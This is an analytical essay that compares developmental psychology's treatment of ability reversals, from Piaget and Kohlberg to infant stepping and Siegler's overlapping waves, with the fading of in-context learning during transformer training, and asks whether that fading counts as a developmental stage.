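Comparing models trained from different random initializations could change the explanation for a result as well as the level of confidence in it. Aoyama and Wilcox cite a study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which grammar scores jumped soon after grammatical attention patterns appeared. Across 25 random initializations, however, the strength of those patterns did not correlate significantly with the models' grammar scores.

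## How have developmental psychologists dealt with reversals?

Children sometimes stop doing things they could do before. Newborns make stepping movements when someone holds them upright, but most three-month-olds don't. A toddler who says "went" may later start saying "goed". Bever (1982) collected research on such cases in *Regressions in Mental Development*. Psychologists who believed in stages had to decide whether a reversal refuted their theory, belonged in it or came from poor measurement. They gave all three answers during a long dispute over moral reasoning.

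### What makes something a stage

Jean Piaget wanted his stages to be real divisions in development, not lines that a researcher draws across a continuous curve. In 1969 Adrien Pinard and Monique Laurendeau analysed the five criteria he had proposed for telling the difference. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, examined the same criteria and found fault with each.

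| Criterion | What it requires | Brainerd's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant sequence | Behaviours from successive stages appear in the same order in every culture | The order may follow from how researchers define the tasks |
| Integration | Each stage absorbs the structures of the one before | It makes the same prediction as invariant sequence |
| Consolidation | Each stage completes its own abilities and prepares for the next stage | It also predicts only a fixed order |
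| Cognitive structure | The abilities of a stage share one underlying organization | Children solve problems with the same structure at quite different ages |
| Equilibration | Periods of rapid change alternate with periods of stability | This would be good evidence, but the abilities appear gradually |

A lost ability most directly threatens the integration criterion. If an early ability disappears without becoming part of anything later, integration fails, but every child could still gain and lose the ability at the same point in the sequence. Brainerd's objection that the two criteria make the same prediction is right about the order in which abilities appear, but not about what happens to the early ability afterwards.

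Coherence across tasks, which falls under cognitive structure, was a problem for stage theories long before anyone worried about reversals. Children understand that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay before they understand that it doesn't change the weight, and they understand volume later still. Piaget placed the first two of these in a single stage. John Flavell, an American psychologist who did much to introduce Piaget's work to English-speaking readers, argued in 1971 that the abilities of one stage need not appear together, because an ability usually keeps maturing after its stage has nominally ended. He also suggested that a child's thinking may be more uniform at the beginning and end of a sequence than in the middle.

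Brainerd's more basic complaint was that psychologists used stages to explain behaviour when they had only described it. Telling a mother that her baby sucks his thumb because he is in the oral stage explains nothing if thumb-sucking is how we know he is in that stage. Brainerd's example of a better theory concerns salamander embryos, which go through five stages of movement, from simple muscle contractions to swimming. Each stage comes with changes in the nervous system that biologists can measure independently of the movement, whereas Piaget had no independent measure of his stages.

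Piaget's fixed sequences were also less informative than they looked. Brainerd points out that multiplication is repeated addition, so no child can multiply without being able to add. If a test found one who could, we would doubt the test. Brainerd calls this a measurement sequence, in which the later ability consists of the earlier one plus something new. The order holds in every culture, but it would hold whichever theory of development were true.

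### Five ways a later ability can relate to an earlier one

Flavell's 1972 classification is more useful for thinking about loss because it describes what happens to the earlier item after the later one appears. He distinguished five relations, which the table illustrates with simple examples.

| Relation | How the later item relates to the earlier one | Example | Must the earlier item survive? |
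|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | It joins the earlier item as an alternative | A child who counts on her fingers also learns to recall sums | Yes |
| Substitution | It replaces the earlier item | A child stops judging the amount of water by its height in the glass | No |
| Modification | It is an improved form of the earlier item | A child who called every four-legged animal "dog" narrows the word to dogs | Not in its old form |
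| Inclusion | It contains the earlier item as a part | Multiplication uses addition | Yes |
| Mediation | The earlier item helps it to develop, without becoming part of it | Counting two rows helps a child see that spreading one out adds nothing to it | No |

Only addition and inclusion require the earlier item to survive. Its disappearance would be strong evidence against either relation, but substitution predicts it. The disappearance is also compatible with mediation, since a child who has understood that rearranging a row of objects doesn't change how many there are can stop counting to check.

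Brainerd's measurement sequences are cases of inclusion. The later ability contains the earlier one, so the order could not have been otherwise and observing it proves little. With substitution, where a later ability replaces an earlier one, the order is often an open question. A child could logically judge the amount of water correctly at four and by its height at six, so if no child does this, we have learned something about children. A fixed order is therefore often most informative in sequences where an earlier ability can disappear.

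The classification is hard to apply because a researcher usually sees only the behaviour and has to guess the relation. A child who stops counting on her fingers may have lost the ability, which is unlikely but would be substitution, or she may just prefer to recall the answer, which would be addition. A record of what she does in class would look the same in both cases.

### Students whose moral reasoning seemed to go backwards

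Lawrence Kohlberg extended Piaget's approach to moral reasoning. He interviewed 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about dilemmas such as that of Heinz, who steals a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. Kohlberg cared less about whether a boy approved of the theft than about his reasons, which he classified into six stages (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). At stage 1, people say that stealing is wrong because you get punished. At stage 2, they think everyone may follow their own interests. At stage 3, they value good motives towards people close to them, and at stage 4, upholding the law so that society can function. At stage 5, they ask what rights any good society should protect, and at stage 6, they reason from universal principles of justice.

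Kohlberg held that people move through these stages in order, without skipping any or going back. He also claimed that each stage integrates the insights of earlier ones. For example, a person at stage 4 still understands that Heinz had good motives, but thinks that society would break down if everyone with good motives stole.

When Kohlberg and Richard Kramer followed the boys into adulthood, some of them did seem to return to an earlier stage. In their 1969 report, about a fifth of the middle-class students scored lower in the middle of college than at the end of high school. These students had been among the most advanced, with a mixture of stage 4 and stage 5 reasoning. In college they said that morality was relative and that people should do what they wanted, which the scoring manual counted as stage 2. By age 25 they had all returned to the mixture of stages 4 and 5.

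Kohlberg and Kramer at first accepted this as a temporary regression. They thought the students had kept their earlier capacities and were using a more primitive way of thinking to free themselves from the morality they had grown up with. Under this interpretation, the sequence has an exception, and the theory needs a separate account of why some people regress temporarily.

Elliot Turiel, who had studied with Kohlberg, proposed instead that the students were moving from stage 4 to stage 5. He thought they had seen that their own society's rules were not binding on everyone, but had not yet worked out principles for judging between societies. Kohlberg adopted this view in 1973, which let him treat the apparent regression as progress and keep the order of the stages intact. The phase became known as stage 4½.

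Turiel's reading made claims that could turn out false, so it didn't protect the theory from all evidence. A student who has rejected the standpoint of society should still be able to explain it, whereas a ten-year-old at stage 2 doesn't yet see things from that standpoint. The relativism should also appear only after stage 4. It would have counted against Turiel's reading if the relativism had appeared in boys who had never reasoned at stage 4, or if the students had been unable to follow a stage 4 argument.

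Kohlberg then revised the scoring. He had already come to think that his first manual relied too much on what people said and too little on the reasoning behind it. According to Crain, he and his colleagues built the new version from interviews with seven boys in the original sample, whom they had retested every three or four years for 20 years. They then applied it to 51 other boys from the same sample, and Colby and colleagues published the results in 1983. Nobody had skipped a stage, and only about 6 per cent of the boys (roughly three) showed signs of regressing. Four other longitudinal studies had similar results, although the figure was higher in two of them, at up to 15 per cent.

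Colby and colleagues compared the remaining reversals with test-retest error, which is how much scores change when the same person repeats the interview within a few weeks. Scores fell more often over those few weeks than over the years between the main interviews. Moral reasoning is unlikely to decline and recover that quickly, so they concluded that measurement error could account for the reversals.

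The comparison somewhat favors the theory, because error should produce fewer falls over long intervals than over short ones. Suppose an error takes half a stage off a boy's score when he repeats the interview. If he repeats it after three weeks, his score falls by half a stage. If he repeats it after four years and has advanced by half a stage in the meantime, the same error leaves his score unchanged. A few boys could therefore have really regressed without pushing the long-term rate of falls above the short-term one.

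The new scoring manual could have removed the original reversal by raising the college scores, since scorers now judged the reasoning behind the relativist slogans, or by lowering the high-school scores, which left less room for a fall. Crain reports that the new manual required clearer evidence for the higher stages. Stage 4 had been dominant by age 16 under the old manual, but under the new one it became dominant only when the boys were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties. High-school students were therefore no longer scored as a mixture of stages 4 and 5, so their college interviews could hardly show a fall from that level.

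Both changes are defensible. The first manual may well have mistaken borrowed phrases for mature reasoning, and Kohlberg tested the revision on boys whose interviews he had not used to write it. But he began the revision partly because of the reversals, and these boys came from the sample in which he had found the reversals. The four other studies are therefore better evidence, even though they found higher rates of reversal.

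### Losing a stage without losing an ability

The revised data also show another kind of decline, which nobody treated as a problem. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph based on the 1983 study, shows stages 1 and 2 dropping sharply in early adolescence, stage 3 rising and then falling, and stage 4 continuing to rise. If people move from one stage to the next, every stage except the last should rise and then fall. In Kohlberg's theory, therefore, later stages replace earlier ones in what people say but integrate them in what people can understand.

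Some direct evidence supports the integration. Crain describes experiments in which James Rest gave adolescents arguments from different stages. They understood the arguments from stages below their own but disliked them, and they preferred the highest stage they heard, even when they didn't fully understand it. An interview that records only the reasons people offer would not have shown this, because people rarely volunteer arguments they think are poor.

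Rest's result concerns which stages people consider better, not the order in which they reach them. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort statements typical of each stage by how sophisticated they were. The rankings matched Kohlberg's order. This supports the idea of a hierarchy of quality, but such a hierarchy could exist even if some people reached the stages in another order or returned to earlier ones.

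Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, conclude from later reviews that Kohlberg's stages form integrated wholes and that people go through them one at a time in a fixed order. They add that researchers have found the first four stages in virtually all cultures. However, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, tested 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence of a particular order. Their questionnaire had people rate ready-made considerations instead of producing their own, and it may not measure the same thing as Kohlberg's interview. Since people understand and often prefer arguments they would not come up with themselves, rating them could easily blur the stages.

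### Steps that vanish and come back in water

A newborn held upright with its feet on a flat surface will often lift one leg and then the other, as if walking. The movement usually disappears at about two months, and most children start to walk at around a year. For a long time the standard explanation was that the maturing brain suppresses a primitive reflex and later builds voluntary walking in its place.

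Esther Thelen, a psychologist who studied how infants learn to move, noticed that babies who had stopped stepping still kicked when lying on their backs, and that the kicks had much the same pattern as the steps. The brain seemed unlikely to suppress a movement in one posture but not in another. Babies gain a lot of fat in their first two months, so Thelen suspected that their legs had become too heavy for them to lift when upright.

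Thelen and her colleagues tested this in 1984 with infants about a month old. When they attached small weights to the infants' legs, roughly matching what a baby would gain over the following weeks, the infants stepped less. When they held infants upright with their legs in water, which carries part of the weight, the infants stepped more. In later work, Thelen held seven-month-olds over a moving treadmill. Most had shown little or no stepping on a still surface, but on the treadmill they stepped with alternating legs.

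Practice also affects stepping. In a 1972 experiment by Philip Zelazo and colleagues, parents exercised their babies' stepping for twelve minutes a day from the second to the eighth week. These infants kept stepping and walked at about 10 months on average, compared with about 12 months for infants who had no such exercise. Each group had only six infants, so the difference in walking age is uncertain. But if the maturing brain were bound to suppress the reflex, practice should not have strengthened it.

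The stepping pattern was still there after babies stopped using it. Psychologists had assumed what Flavell called substitution, with walking replacing the reflex after a gap. The experiments don't rule out changes in the brain, which may also make stepping less likely. But observing babies only on dry land could not have shown that weight was involved, however many babies took part and however regularly they stopped stepping at two months.

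### Correct verbs, then mistakes

English-speaking children often use irregular past tenses correctly for months and then begin to say "comed" or "goed". This pattern is usually described as a U-shaped curve, in which performance starts high, drops and recovers. In 1992, Gary Marcus and colleagues checked that description against 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 83 children.

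The error rate was the number of wrong regular forms, such as "comed", as a share of those forms plus correct irregular ones. Half of the children had a rate of 2.5 per cent or less, which is at most one error for every 39 correct forms. A few made the mistake much more often, and one boy, identified as Abe, did so nearly a quarter of the time. The errors continued at a roughly constant low rate from about age two until school age.

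The reversal is real, because children made no errors for a long period before their first one, but it is very shallow. Correct forms remained far more common than errors throughout. The dramatic U in many accounts comes from concentrating on the mistakes, which adults notice, without considering how many opportunities children had to make them.

Marcus and colleagues explain the errors as a side effect of progress. Children first store "came" as a separate word, and later learn to add "-ed" to any verb. Remembering "came" in time blocks the rule, but if they don't remember it, they apply the rule and say "comed". As this explanation predicts, the errors begin at about the time children start to mark regular verbs reliably, and children make fewer of them on verbs their parents use often. Other researchers think a single memory system could produce the same pattern without a separate rule,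 and the dispute is not settled.

On either account, the child still knows the word "came". The relation is closest to Flavell's addition, since adults still use both ways of forming the past tense. Addition keeps the earlier ability, but here it also made children temporarily worse at past tenses they had been getting right.

### Strategies that overlap

Robert Siegler objected to the idea behind most of these debates, that a child has one way of thinking at a time. In his overlapping-waves theory, which he set out most fully in 1996, children of any age have several strategies for the same problem. Each strategy becomes more or less common over time, and new ones appear. Plotted against age, the frequencies look like a series of waves rather than the staircase a stage theory predicts.

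The theory came partly from the range of strategies that Siegler found among five-year-olds doing simple addition, and partly from a 1987 study in which he asked children how they had solved each problem. Earlier researchers had looked at average solution times and concluded that young children add by counting up from the larger number, so that 3 + 5 becomes "five, six, seven, eight". Siegler's averages fitted that conclusion too, but they hid how much the children's methods varied. The children said they had counted up from the larger number on only about a third of the problems. On the rest they recalled the answer, counted everything from one, broke the problem into easier ones or guessed.

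When children use a mixture of strategies, some reversals are inevitable. If a child uses an advanced strategy on 60 per cent of problems and a simpler one on the rest, and a researcher gives her one problem today and one tomorrow, there is a 24 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.4) that she will use the advanced strategy first and the simpler one second, even though nothing about her has changed. Longer tests make such reversals less common but don't eliminate them. In Kohlberg's revised data, people reasoned at their dominant stage only about two-thirds of the time, so some of the drops in stage between interviews may have come from which reasons a person happened to give that day.

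Siegler's closer studies of learning showed the same thing. He and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds addition problems over eleven weeks. Most of the children discovered for themselves how to count up from the larger number, but kept using their old methods much of the time. A child who goes back to counting from one the day after this discovery has not regressed in any interesting sense.

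The theory allows the waves to come in a fixed order. In every child, counting everything from one could peak first, counting up from the larger number second, and recall last. The sequence of dominant strategies would then be as fixed as any of Piaget's. The graph of Kohlberg's stages, in which stage 3 rises and then falls as stage 4 grows, looks much like those in Siegler's book. But Siegler denies that the child as a whole is ever "at" one of these points, and he treats the mixture as normal, whereas Kohlberg treated it as a sign of transition.

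This flexibility makes the theory harder to test, because a theory that expects strategies to rise and fall can explain almost any reversal. Siegler partly avoids this problem by specifying how children choose. They tend to use whichever strategy gives a correct answer quickly, so they should recall the answers to easy problems and go back to counting on hard ones. Children do this fairly consistently. The overlapping-waves theory would have a hard time explaining a child who returned to a slower, less accurate method on problems whose answers she already knew well, and kept using it.

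## Does fading break a stage claim, or is it a later stage?

Fading refutes the claim that a model keeps whatever abilities it acquires, but not the claim that strategies take over in a fixed order, because the loss of in-context learning (ICL) could be one step in that order. Few researchers have addressed the question directly, so this answer is an analysis of results mostly collected for other purposes.

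Kendiukhov takes the clearest position, that a model's apparent strategy is "a developmental stage that could change with further training". Hoogland and colleagues also count declines in ability as part of development. Their regression model gets worse at ICL on unusually large inputs during two of its five stages. They don't claim that other transformers go through the same stages.

Turnbull and Simon describe the general solution in regression as a milestone on the way to memorization. This places it in a sequence, but they deny that it is a separate strategy. Ku and colleagues think the order depends on the task, with the strategy that is easier to learn coming first and the one that works better in the long run coming last.

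### Four versions of the claim

"Training passes through fixed stages" can mean at least four things, and the evidence is much stronger against some of them than others.

| Version | Result that decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A. A model keeps what it acquires | The two-layer labelling model could not use new labels by the end of training | False for abilities, partly true for circuits |
| B. Abilities first appear in a fixed order | Training on a different kind of data first let the later strategy appear before ICL | False |
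| C. Strategies dominate in a fixed order | ICL dominated first with labels, and in-weights learning (IWL) dominated first with sine waves | False across tasks |
| D. The order is fixed for a given task, data distribution and architecture | Models trained on the same 94 Markov chains split by seed | False near a threshold, plausible elsewhere |

The test with new labels is better evidence on version A than the test with swapped labels. The score on swapped labels could fall even if the model still had ICL, because the model gave more weight to stored associations. Stored associations favour neither of the new labels, 0 and 1, so a model with working ICL should still have been able to use it. The ICL circuit also needs first-layer heads that attend to the previous position, and these heads had stopped doing so.

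The model keeps some parts of its in-context learning (ICL) circuit after ICL fades. In the two-layer experiments, the second layer's function barely changed, and the final strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), still used that layer. These results suggest that Kendiukhov is only partly right in writing that the model dismantles its ICL circuit and replaces it with one for in-weights learning.

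Version B allows no exceptions, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. Singh and colleagues describe ICL as emerging faster than CIWL on their ordinary data. But when they first trained models on sequences that only CIWL could solve and then switched to ordinary data, ICL emerged temporarily in models that had already begun to learn CIWL. The task and architecture were the same in both cases, so neither can fix the order of onset.

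Version C gets some support from Dragutinović and colleagues, who summarize earlier work as showing that a model that can solve a task either from the context or by memorizing will use ICL first and gradually switch to IWL. The sine-wave runs went in the opposite order, but they don't quite meet this condition, because the wave changed at every step and a model could never solve the task completely from its weights. The same is true of the runs with 100 characters, where labels sometimes changed and one context label in twenty was wrong.

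The rule could therefore still hold for tasks that either strategy can solve completely. However, in the small labelling model with MLPs and five drawings per class, ICL faded and then returned, although both strategies could solve the task. A rule about the first switch might hold there, but a rule about the final switch is doubtful.

Version D is the most defensible, and the seed split refutes it only if it is meant to hold without exception. The models split at 94 chains, close to the number at which a bigram inference phase begins to appear. In the labelling model, changing the seed only shifted the timing.

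Version D leaves unclear how much "a given data distribution" has to include. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with nearly fixed features on only four regression tasks in three dimensions, chosen so that their average was zero and their spread was the same in every direction. The network began to solve new tasks after about a million examples and still had not memorized the four training tasks after a billion. Four randomly chosen tasks would usually lack this balance and could produce a different sequence.

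Version D can handle each exception by adding a condition, such as the order of the data, the regularization or the type of position encoding. If the conditions include the seed, the claim becomes trivial, because repeating the same calculation gives the same run. The claim is informative only if it leaves something free to vary, and the seed is the obvious choice because researchers don't usually select it for its effect on development.

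### The case for a later stage

A model that has lost ICL differs from the model at the start of training. Before either strategy forms, the two-layer model can only guess between the two labels in the context, so it scores about 50 per cent on both the ICL and CIWL tests. At the end it is again at chance on the ICL test but almost perfect on the CIWL test. A researcher who used only the ICL test could mistake the end of development for a return to the beginning. Kohlberg arguably made a similar mistake in his first scoring manual, which put relativist college students at the same stage as ten-year-olds.

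The final strategy also uses parts that ICL used. This distinguishes the change from simple damage, which would break parts without giving them a new function. The two strategies even help each other develop. Singh and colleagues call one side of this "backwards hysteresis", meaning that a strategy that dominates later can affect how an earlier one develops. The same training process built both strategies and the loss kept falling, so it is hard to call the change an interruption of development.

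The sequence also recurs in models with very different mechanisms, which suggests that the order does not depend on one peculiar circuit. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that their one-layer transformer lost its general solution in the urn task without learning induction heads. Turnbull and Simon found the same sequence in kernel regression, which has no attention heads.

Ku and colleagues compare the loss to genetic assimilation, a biological precedent for treating it as progress. Conrad Waddington demonstrated genetic assimilation in fruit flies. A heat shock during development caused some of his flies to grow wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies, and eventually their descendants grew such wings without the shock. Similarly, a trained model no longer needs the pairings in its context. But Waddington's selection didn't necessarily remove the flies' ability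 to respond to other environmental signals, whereas the labelling model lost a general ability.

Researchers already accept that a developmental phase can consist of losing something. Kendiukhov describes work on grokking by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who divided training into memorization, the formation of a general circuit, and a "cleanup" phase in which the network removes what it memorized. If losing memorized answers can be a phase, losing a general method can be one too, even if people wanted to use that method.

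Turnbull and Simon's theory is the most precise form of the later-stage reading. In it, the kernel keeps the terms that resemble ridge regression and adds terms that memorize. The model loses the ability to solve new tasks because of these added terms, so version A can be true of the components of a solution but false of the ability they produced.

### The case against

The change is gradual. In the two-layer run, ICL and CIWL were both above chance from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, which is about 85 per cent of the training before ICL disappeared. Dragutinović and colleagues also found a slow decline in their nearest-city task. Singh and colleagues report a single learning rate for the two-layer model, so a falling learning rate probably didn't cause the slow change there, though it may have done so in the 2023 experiments.

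Two stages can have a gradual boundary between them. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, with brief pauses between them. But a stage should last for some time, and the period of ICL dominance looks more like a peak than a plateau. The score on swapped labels rose and then fell to zero, and only the final state was clearly stable.

The model can also skip the supposed stage. When Singh and colleagues blocked the attention that ICL depends on, CIWL developed at about the same time as before. In Piaget's account, no child can skip a stage, because each stage depends on the one before it. In the two-layer model, ICL usually comes first because it is faster to learn, not because CIWL requires it. The order may be very regular, but slowing one strategy or speeding up the other can change it.

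This fits the change of order between tasks, since the strategy that is easier to learn depends on the task. Ku and colleagues replace a list of stages with a rule based on how easy each strategy is to learn and how accurate it is in the long run. The rule is more informative than any one order because it covers both tasks.

The split between seeds is a more serious problem for predicting how a single model will develop. If seeds changed only the timing, a researcher could still predict which phase comes next. But near a threshold, two models with the same architecture and data can go through different phases, even if they eventually reach the same solution.

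Stages also don't always move from simple to complex solutions, so a later stage can't be defined simply as the more complex one. Carroll and colleagues explain the shift away from ridge regression as a move to a more complex, more accurate solution. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, however, the estimated complexity fell sharply while the model was losing ICL on large inputs. They write that existing theories of neural network development don't account for stages in which complexity falls. The two results concern different kinds of fading, so they don't contradict each other.

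### Can researchers rename any reversal as a stage?

A theorist who adds a stage after every reversal can never be wrong, so the later-stage reading needs some protection against this.

Current methods for finding stages provide only part of that protection. Hoogland and colleagues smooth the curve of their complexity measure, calculate its slope against the logarithm of training time, and place boundaries where the slope is close to zero. A researcher can apply this rule without knowing what the model has learned, which makes it harder to choose boundaries that fit a preferred story.

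But the rule also produced a last stage in both of Hoogland and colleagues' models in which they found no significant change. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the language model's last stage as distinct but notes that its main developmental changes are undetermined. Until researchers find such a change, it is safer to call this period a segment of the complexity curve.

Other boundaries depend more on judgement. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) studies small models that learn to sort lists. In the most common sequence, the loss first falls quickly, then two attention heads copy partly overlapping sets of items, and finally the heads specialize. The paper bases these boundaries partly on visible patterns in the heads, and acknowledges that the overlapping stage would not have been defined without looking at them.

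That paper also names exceptions, which makes its sequence easier to test. Models trained with weight decay but without layer normalization had no overlapping stage, which is informative about training. A model with only one head had no specialization stage, but this follows from the definition, since one head cannot divide the work.

Researchers can also avoid inventing stages after the fact by borrowing a sequence from another field. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) uses a framework from research on human learning, in which people are first bad at a skill without knowing it, then realize they are bad at it, then perform it with conscious effort, and finally perform it without that effort. The paper claims that language-model training predictably follows these four stages. This sequence already includes a kind of fading, because conscious effort disappears once someone masters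 the skill.

The borrowed framework fixes the number and order of the stages in advance, but not how to recognize them in a model. Researchers need to fix the measurements in advance as well as the names, because they can divide almost any improving curve into four parts if they choose the measurements after seeing the results.

### Conditions for counting fading as a stage

The later-stage reading becomes testable if a reversal has to meet four conditions:

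- Researchers predict it before the run. They should say which strategy will take over, how they will measure it and what result would show that they were wrong.
- It recurs across seeds. If one run in four broke the order, three runs would all follow it 42 per cent of the time, while ten would do so only about 6 per cent of the time.
- The new state differs from the state before the lost ability appeared. At least one test, chosen in advance, should separate them.
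- The change is larger than measurement error. It should exceed the variation between repeated tests of the same checkpoint and between neighbouring checkpoints.

An intervention would test the prediction better than another ordinary run. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that a resemblance between a model's learning curve and a child's development is only a correlation. Stronger evidence would come from changing the training procedure, the order of the data or the architecture and checking whether the model's development changes as the theory predicts.

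Some work on regression meets this standard fairly well. Turnbull and Simon's theory gives the order in which solutions appear and an estimate of when the general one should appear. A kernel should need roughly *L*²*d*²/2 training examples to learn the third-degree terms, where *L* is the number of labelled points in each context and *d* is the number of dimensions. With seven points and five dimensions, this is about 600 examples. In their kurtosis experiment, they changed the training tasks in a way that should delay memorization, and transformers did memorize later.

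### The two-layer run, condition by condition

The two-layer labelling run is the best case for applying the conditions because Singh and colleagues measured both its behaviour and its circuits. The results for behaviour differ from those for circuits.

| Condition | Behaviour: CIWL replaces ICL | Circuits: first-layer heads change role |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted before the run | Partly | No |
| Recurs across seeds | Yes, in a few seeds | Not shown |
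| Differs from the state before ICL | Yes | Yes |
| Larger than measurement error | Yes | Yes |
| Flavell's category | Substitution | Modification |

At the level of behaviour, the prediction is only partly met. Singh and colleagues set out to reproduce the rise and fall of ICL, which the 2023 experiments had given good reason to expect. They describe the strategy that replaced it, CIWL, as surprising. But they correctly predicted that ICL would persist if the matching drawing in the context was identical to the query. A prediction about when the later stage should fail to arrive is less likely to be right by accident than a prediction that ICL will fade again.

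The behaviour recurred in every reported seed, and its timing depended mainly on the initial weights. This shows that the main run was not a fluke, but there were too few seeds to rule out occasional exceptions.

The final behaviour clearly differs from the behaviour before ICL, as the score on the CIWL test shows. The score on swapped labels also fell from above 50 per cent to zero, which is well beyond measurement error. If a test has 1,000 sequences, the standard error of its score is at most 1.6 percentage points, and the fall was more than thirty times that.

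In Flavell's terms, the relation between the two behaviours is substitution, because the later one replaces the earlier. During the mixed period it would have looked like addition, in which a new strategy joins the old one as an alternative. A researcher who stopped training at 10 million sequences could reasonably have called it addition, because the loss of the earlier behaviour is visible only in the longer run.

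No one predicted the circuit-level change in advance. Singh and colleagues examined saved checkpoints and found that the first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous position to attending to their own. They then tested this explanation well by swapping layers between checkpoints, but those tests used the same run. A new run could now show whether the same change in role happens again.

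Recurrence across training runs is the least supported part of the case for a circuit stage. The behaviour follows similar curves across repeated seeds, but the detailed circuit analysis concerns one main run, and similar behaviour doesn't prove that the circuits are the same. Any circuit stage should also be defined by what the first layer does rather than by specific heads, since other heads can take over if the usual ones are missing.

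The other two conditions are easier to meet. The layer exchanges show that the final second layer differs from the untrained one. The effects are also large, since removing the first layer's contribution to the second-layer keys brought CIWL accuracy close to chance.

The circuit as a whole fits modification better than substitution, because the second layer still matches and copies but receives different information from the first. It does not fit inclusion, because the later circuit does not contain the whole ICL circuit. The first layer taken alone is closer to substitution, so even for circuits, the category depends on how much of the network counts as the earlier item.

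Mediation, in which an earlier ability helps a later one develop, doesn't fit the evidence. Ku and colleagues ask whether early ICL might act as a scaffold for IWL, by analogy with the Baldwin effect, in which learning a behaviour helps animals survive long enough for evolution to build it into their genes. In the two-layer model, blocking ICL barely affected the development of CIWL, so ICL probably wasn't a necessary scaffold there. The clearest help ran in the opposite direction, from the slower strategy to the one that appeared first, and none of Flavell's five categories covers that.

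The loss of ICL can count as a later behavioural stage in this setting if "stage" means a distinct and repeatable state. It isn't a stage in the stronger sense that the next stage depends on it. The evidence for a matching sequence of circuits is good for one run, but it doesn't yet support a general claim about development.

### Overlapping waves

Siegler's overlapping-waves theory describes the middle of the training run better than a stage theory does, because it treats the mixed period as an ordinary part of development rather than a blurred boundary between two stages.

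A stage account describes that mixed period as a transition and gives no particular reason to expect the strategy to depend on the item. The waves account predicts that a model will use memory for some items and context for others at the same checkpoint, depending on which works better. Bryan Chan and colleagues found such a pattern in 2024, when their transformers lost ICL sooner for common classes than for rare ones.

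The same prediction could be tested in the two-layer run, at the point where the score on swapped labels is 50 per cent. That score is an average, so it can't be used to tell which sequences the model answers from the context. Under the waves account, the model should answer from the context more often when the matching drawing closely resembles the query, because copying is then more reliable. If the model's strategy didn't depend on how similar the drawings were or how well it had memorized the class, describing the change as waves would add little to describing it as a gradual transition.

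The comparison with children is limited because a child may solve the same sum in different ways on two days, while a saved checkpoint gives the same probabilities each time it receives the same input. A checkpoint can therefore mix strategies only by using different ones for different inputs or by compromising between them within a single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula describes such a compromise by averaging the outputs of two predictors, whereas Siegler's children chose one strategy for each problem.

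The waves account also allows an old strategy to return when conditions favour it again. This fits the return of ICL in the small model with MLPs, whereas a stage account with no going back would need an exception or an extra stage. Siegler's theory is testable because it includes a rule for how children choose strategies. A theory of transformers would need a similar rule to predict when ICL should come back, rather than only allow for its return.

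The end of the two-layer run is harder for the waves account to explain. Siegler expects older methods to remain available for hard problems, but the model could no longer use ICL even when the labels were new, so that memory could not help. A stage account predicts such complete replacement more naturally.
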